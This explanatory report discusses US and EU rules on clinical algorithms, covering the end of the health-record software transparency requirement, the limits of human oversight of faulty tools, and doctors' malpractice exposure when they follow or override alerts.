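The transparency rule for health-record software is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published the final rule ending it on 28 October 2026. The change takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). From then on, makers of certified software will no longer have to provide the 31 facts or apply risk management to their predictive tools. This will affect most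 American hospitals, since 96% had certified record software in 2021, according to the Federal Register (2025).

ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. ONC also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic replies that many tools built into health records fall outside the FDA's device review, so only the discrimination rule covers them. The 2016 law closes part of this gap, because a vendor that hides the basis for its software's recommendations risks having the software treated as a device. But a doctor who understands why a tool made a recommendation may still not know how often the tool is right.

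Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 facts in their purchase contracts, and again with every update. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer cases of its own, so it loses most from the change.

### Does human oversight shift the blame?

Laws like the AI Act depend on a person to catch a tool's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that relied on such oversight and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. Requiring oversight then makes a faulty tool seem safe enough to adopt. When the tool fails, the blame falls on the person assigned to oversee it rather than on the agency that bought it or the company that made it.

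Much of the evidence on over-reliance suggests that a duty to "remain aware" of automation bias may achieve as little as the written warnings that followed the Loomis case. Warnings and a 20-hour course did not reliably help people reject wrong outputs. Reviewers may also lack time. Someone who has to review 300 outputs in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, which is too short to reread a patient's history, however well trained the reviewer is.

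Oversight sometimes works. Allegheny County's call screeners, who had the original records and the authority to disagree, limited the damage from faulty scores. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers reversed about 58% of the cases the AI had not approved. Without the reviewers, many more patients would have been refused, though these figures don't prove that the reviewers were right.

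The AI Act also addresses part of the objection by placing duties on the provider and the organisation as well as the individual. A hospital that gives a reviewer 96 seconds and no access to the record has arguably not given her the support that Article 26 requires. But an organisation can document training and authority without showing that anyone catches errors. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a tool, and to submit that evidence to public review. A hospital could similarly test its reviewers on past cases, some with known errors, and count how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they reject. If they catch hardly any errors, the hospital should improve the tool or the working conditions, or stop counting the review as a safeguard.

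### Liability for following or overriding a tool

American malpractice law generally requires doctors to act as a reasonably competent colleague would. Doctors can therefore be liable even if they followed a tool, and overriding one is not negligence in itself. But a jury may judge a doctor more harshly for overriding a correct alert than for following a false one, because the override leaves a record of the warning, while a needless test usually does little visible harm. Fear of being sued can therefore lead doctors to follow alerts they have good reason to doubt.

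A short note written at the time is a doctor's best protection against being judged in hindsight. "Alert seen, patient examined, fever explained by vaccine, recheck in two hours" shows what the doctor knew and why she disagreed with the alert. Such notes also give the hospital the data it needs to check whether its doctors are usually right to override alerts.

A 2024 EU directive will make it easier to claim compensation from software makers. It treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defective tool won't have to prove negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.
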